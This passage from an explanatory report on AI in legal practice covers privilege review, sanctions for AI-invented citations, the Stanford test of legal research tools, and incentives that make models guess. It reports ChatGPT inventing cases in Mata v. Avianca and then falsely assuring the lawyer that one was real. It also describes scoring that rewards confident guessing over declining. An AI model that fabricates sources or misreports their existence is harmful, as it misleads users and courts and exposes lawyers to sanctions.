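Leaving a relevant document in the unread pile mostly hurts the other side. The party that missed it may face sanctions if anyone finds out, but otherwise it may even benefit, as an insurer may when it wrongly denies a claim. Handing over a privileged document hurts the party that made the mistake, because its opponent may learn what its lawyers think of the case, and it may lose the right to keep the document out of court. L in the cost rule is therefore much higher for a privilege mistake. Many lawyers who let software judge relevance still read for privilege document by document, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026).

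The firm says the software is also worse at this task. Relevance usually shows in a document's words, but privilege can depend on facts outside it. An email from a company lawyer may give legal advice, which is privileged, or business advice, which generally isn't. The company may also have lost the privilege if someone later forwarded the advice to an outsider, which the original email wouldn't show.

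Checking for privilege is affordable because the relevance review comes first. Nobody hands over the 500,000 unread documents, so any privileged ones among them stay private. Only the 19,000 relevant documents need a privilege check, which costs about $12,700. Relativity describes the same division of work in a customer story. Its AI made first decisions on about 100,000 documents in 12 hours, then lawyers read every document it had marked relevant or borderline and checked for privilege.

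The privilege error rate alone understates the risk to a firm that skipped that reading and handed over everything the AI marked relevant. At the language model's 29% precision in the Redgrave test, about seven in ten of the documents the firm handed over would be irrelevant, and each could reveal something private. In a 2010 case that Grossman and Cormack cite, a court counted overproduction of more than 30% as one reason to find that a company had waived privilege.

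Under U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), accidentally disclosing a document in a federal case doesn't waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Once notified, the other side must return the document, destroy it, or set it aside until the court settles any dispute. According to the rule's official notes, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as a reasonable step.

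A party that relies on software still needs evidence that it works. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), decided shortly before Rule 502 took effect, the defendants had screened for privilege with keywords and accidentally handed over 165 documents that they said were privileged. The judge held that they had waived any privilege. According to Decover's *Generative AI*, the ruling means that a party has to prove its search was reasonable, and an undocumented keyword search that nobody checked by sampling can't prove that.

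Parties can get firmer protection by asking the court for an order under Rule 502(d), which can provide that disclosing a privileged document in the case doesn't waive privilege, regardless of how careful anyone was. Suppose such an order cuts the average harm from a leaked document from $10,000 to $500. If reviewers never missed a privileged document, reading one would be worth 67 cents only when the risk exceeded about 0.13%, up from about 0.007%. Software could then clear many routine documents, such as invoices and newsletters, while lawyers read anything sent to or from a lawyer. The most sensitive documents will probably still go to a person, because the order can't undo what the other side's lawyers learn from reading them.

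## Legal research tools: the cost of an AI that answers when it should decline

A lawyer can read a sample of documents and leave hundreds of thousands unread, but has to check every case cited in a brief. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did not check theirs. Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, worked in state courts, and his firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. He asked ChatGPT for cases that would support extending the deadline.

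ChatGPT first gave a general argument without any cases. When Schwartz asked for some, it made them up, including judges' names and quotations. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023 after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases. Schwartz did look up one, Varghese, but couldn't find it and assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it replied that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He trusted that reply over his failed search, which was better evidence.

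In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He sanctioned two lawyers and their firm because they filed fake opinions written by ChatGPT and stood by them after the court and the opposing airline questioned them. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

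### Invented citations since Mata

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many entries record only a warning. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000.

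These figures don't measure how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant courts or both. Other countries have the same problem. A British tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026)). A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, reportedly a national record (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)).

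The largest American penalty in the database is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) explains how the judge reached that figure. The plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations attributed to real sources. The judge fined the lead lawyer $500 for each case and $1,000 for each quotation, at rates a state appeals court had adopted nine days earlier. That came to $15,500. The other $94,704 went towards the defendants' legal fees, and a local lawyer who had left all the briefing to his colleague had to pay 15% of that amount.

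The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, without a ruling on the merits. Joanne Couvrette had been seeking $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge cited evidence that Couvrette had probably drafted the briefs with AI herself. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026. The next largest award in the database is $85,568, in a Florida case.

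### Why the lawyer still has to check

Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. An appeals court in New York has held that the rule requires lawyers at least to read the cases they cite. Another appeals court, quoted by Vaquill, said that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a machine invented the case.

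Lawyers still have to check the output of better-known tools. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. The court said the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. The American Bar Association's guidance is slightly more flexible because it lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, but it sets no level of reliability at which a lawyer could stop checking.

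Courts also penalize fake citations when most of the citations in a brief are accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, in which the lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes. A judge can't rely on a brief with 90% accurate citations without knowing which ones are accurate.

Some judges now expect lawyers to catch fake citations in the other side's filings as well as their own. A June 2026 ABA Journal article, excerpted by Currier (2026), reports that courts have admonished lawyers who missed them, and in at least two cases refused those lawyers fees or other relief. Both sides may therefore pay to have the same citations checked.

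A tool's confidence doesn't by itself remove the need to check its citations. If a perfectly calibrated tool reports 99% confidence in each citation, about one in 100 will still be wrong, and the lawyer who signed the brief will have to answer for it.

### The Stanford test

In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study by mostly Stanford researchers, tested such claims on three commercial products and compared them with GPT-4.

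All three products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a legal database, then gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This should prevent invented cases because the model is given real ones, but the search can return the wrong case, or the model can misinterpret the right one.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. About 40% were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 35% depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. The rest asked for simple facts or contained a false premise. Legal experts on the team graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims,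 and as incomplete if the tool declined or gave a correct answer without citations.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Wrong | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Share of complete answers that were wrong | 21% | 44% | 46% |

All three were wrong less often than GPT-4, which had no database to search. But some of their errors involved real cases rather than invented ones. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, and once reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by someone else. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense. Errors like these take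 longer to catch than a fake case, because the lawyer has to read the opinion instead of searching for its name.

Ask Practical Law AI shows that a tool can decline often and still be unreliable. It failed to give a complete answer to more than three in five questions, yet it was wrong on about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong. Magesh and colleagues attribute the incomplete answers to its small library, which held only practice guides by the company's lawyers and no court decisions. It declined when its library had nothing on the subject, which is different from declining when its answer was likely to be wrong. On the risk-coverage curve, it had low coverage but still a high selective error rate.

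These rates are for software from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and language models have improved greatly since, so today's rates are probably lower. The test also included some trick questions that a practising lawyer would rarely ask.

Court records are more recent. Vaquill found that courts had named a tool in only 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. They named ChatGPT or another GPT model in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers in 30 to 40. In one week of April 2026, Charlotin recorded a brief with three invented cases from Lexis's newer assistant, Protégé, and another brief with one invented case from CoCounsel. In January a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $4,000 over eight fake citations from a tool the judge called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000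 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026)).

Invented cases from professional tools still reach the courts, but these records can't be used to calculate an error rate because they leave out correct answers. They may also overstate the share of invented cases that came from legal products. The lawyer in trouble is often the one who names the tool, and looks more careful if the fake case came from Lexis than if it came from a free chatbot.

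### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If blank and wrong answers both score zero, the student should always guess. Most tests that developers use to compare models are scored this way, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, whereas if it declines to answer them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing scores higher, 70 to 60. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores 40 and declining still scores 60.

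The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With one point for a right answer, a deduction of k for a wrong one and zero for declining, a model that is right with probability p should answer when

p − (1 − p) × k > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. This is Chow's rule applied to exam marks. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

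The same scoring changes the ranking of the Stanford products. Without a penalty, Westlaw's tool scores 42 points per 100 questions and Ask Practical Law AI scores 20. If each wrong answer loses two points, Westlaw's tool falls to −24 and Ask Practical Law AI to −14. Lexis+ AI stays ahead of both at 31, but it also drops below zero once the penalty reaches about four points, and a lawyer who relied on its answers unchecked would then do better with a tool that declined every question.

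Better scoring would remove the incentive to guess, but the developer would still need a usable signal of confidence to identify which of the model's answers are doubtful.

### The length of the reasoning as a sign of doubt

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they tend to write more when a question is hard for them. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), both at Caltech, tried using the length of this working, which is easy to measure, to decide when to defer. They sent the questions with the longest working to a person and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

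They used 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, keeping only those with a numerical answer.

| Model | Error rate with no deferral | Result of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | Below 1% after deferring 7.5% of questions |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | About 3% after deferring 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | No improvement |

For Qwen3, this means about 38 questions went to a person, including roughly 10 of the 14 that the model got wrong. A random 38 would have included about one. That is very good sorting, but with only 14 errors, the result could be quite different on another 500 questions. The signal's failure with o3 suggests that it depends on how the developer trained the model. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised the length of o3's working, which would make that length a poorer guide to difficulty.

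They also tried to save time by putting a faster, weaker model in front of the reasoning model. It answered the questions it was confident about, sent those it rated as hopeless straight to a person, and passed the rest to the reasoning model. When the faster model answered half of the questions itself, the average response time fell by about 27% for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, while accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The time saving was smaller than expected because the faster model had taken the easy questions, leaving the reasoning model with those that took it longest.

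The study assumes that the person answers instantly and is always right, though people did badly on the wildlife photographs that a machine had deferred.

The method might not work as well in law, for several reasons. A competition problem has one correct number and includes everything needed to find it, while a legal question may have no settled answer. The model's answer may also contain a dozen statements, any of which could be wrong independently of the others. A lawyer can't tell from a single measure of length which of four citations to check.

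The errors also have different causes. A model that struggles with a proof writes more, but a model that has retrieved an overruled case may summarise it quickly, with no sign of difficulty. The case looks routine because the later decision is missing, just as a renewal request in Utah looked routine when the patient's kidney test was missing. Someone should test whether reasoning length predicts errors on legal questions before a law firm relies on it.

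### The time it takes to check everything

Suppose a research question takes a lawyer an hour without AI, and asking an AI tool and reading its answer takes five minutes. Each complete answer cites four cases, and the lawyer spends five minutes on each case, reading the relevant passage and checking that no later court has overruled it. If the answer is incomplete or fails the check, the lawyer then does the full hour of research.

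An accurate answer therefore takes 25 minutes, an incomplete one 65 and a wrong one 85. At the Stanford rates, the average time is about 42 minutes with Lexis+ AI, 55 with Westlaw's tool and 60 with Ask Practical Law AI.

Lexis+ AI saves 18 minutes a question even though the lawyer checks everything, because a case takes less time to check than to find. It would still save time if each check took up to about ten minutes. Westlaw's tool is wrong on a third of the questions but still saves five minutes a question. Ask Practical Law AI saves no time, because it so often leaves the lawyer to start from scratch.

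A tool should decline much less often when a lawyer checks every answer. An answer takes 20 minutes to check and saves an hour if it is right, so it is worth having whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If the answer will go into a brief unchecked, even a 90% chance is far too low. No single threshold suits both uses, so a vendor would do better to show the tool's confidence in each citation or let the lawyer set the threshold.

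The next table starts from the Lexis+ AI figures and changes how well the tool declines and whether the lawyer has to check.

| | Average time per question |
|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes |
| Tool as tested, everything checked | 42 minutes |
| Tool declines every question it would get wrong, everything checked | 39 minutes |
| Tool declines every question it would get wrong, nothing checked | 26 minutes |
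| Tool is always right, everything checked | 25 minutes |

Perfect deferral saves only three minutes if the lawyer still has to check every answer. Being able to skip the checks saves another 13 minutes. A tool that answers only 65% of questions but never needs checking is almost as fast as one that is always right but still needs checking every time.

The example overstates how reliable checking is, because it assumes the lawyer catches every error. LoDuca's review caught none, and a lawyer who has found 50 citations in a row to be correct may read the next one less carefully.

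### When a lawyer could skip a check

At $400 an hour, a five-minute check costs $33. If an invented case cost the lawyer only Oregon's $500 fine, a lawyer following the cost rule would skip the check whenever the risk of a fake was below 6.7%. If courts caught only half of the fakes, the threshold would be about 13%. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," wrote the judge in *Couvrette*, who added the other side's legal fees so that a lawyer couldn't treat the fine as a price worth paying. The total came to about $4,800 for each invented case or quotation, which lowers the threshold to 0.7%, even before counting the lost claim.

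Software can save lawyers some time by checking whether a case exists and comparing quotations with the original text. Charlotin has built one such tool, PelAIkan, which detects fake references. If a tool like this cut the lawyer's checking time from five minutes a case to three, the average with Lexis+ AI would fall from 42 minutes to 36. The lawyer would spend the remaining three minutes checking whether the case supports the argument, which is harder to automate. Many of the errors in the Stanford test were of this kind.

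Automated filtering can also hide errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the answer. A lawyer who checked only the citations would have missed the bad law.

A vendor could also guarantee its citations, paying, say, $5,000 for each one that turned out to be false. If one citation in 10,000 were false, the guarantee would cost the vendor 50 cents a citation, and a lawyer would happily pay that to avoid a $33 check. If one in 100 were false, it would cost $50, and the lawyer could do the check for less. But the vendor could guarantee only the citations it was surest of and mark the others for the lawyer to read. Its profit would then depend on how well the tool sorted safe citations from doubtful ones.

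Some makers of eye-screening AI have accepted liability in this way, but a legal research vendor that did the same could repay only a lawyer's fine, and courts can also suspend lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, largely because they hadn't been candid about the source of their errors.

Courts would therefore also have to accept reliance on a proven tool as a reasonable inquiry, much as they accept a sampled document review. They are currently moving in the opposite direction. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule could still allow software to do the verifying if someone measured how often the software missed a false citation and the court accepted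 that rate.
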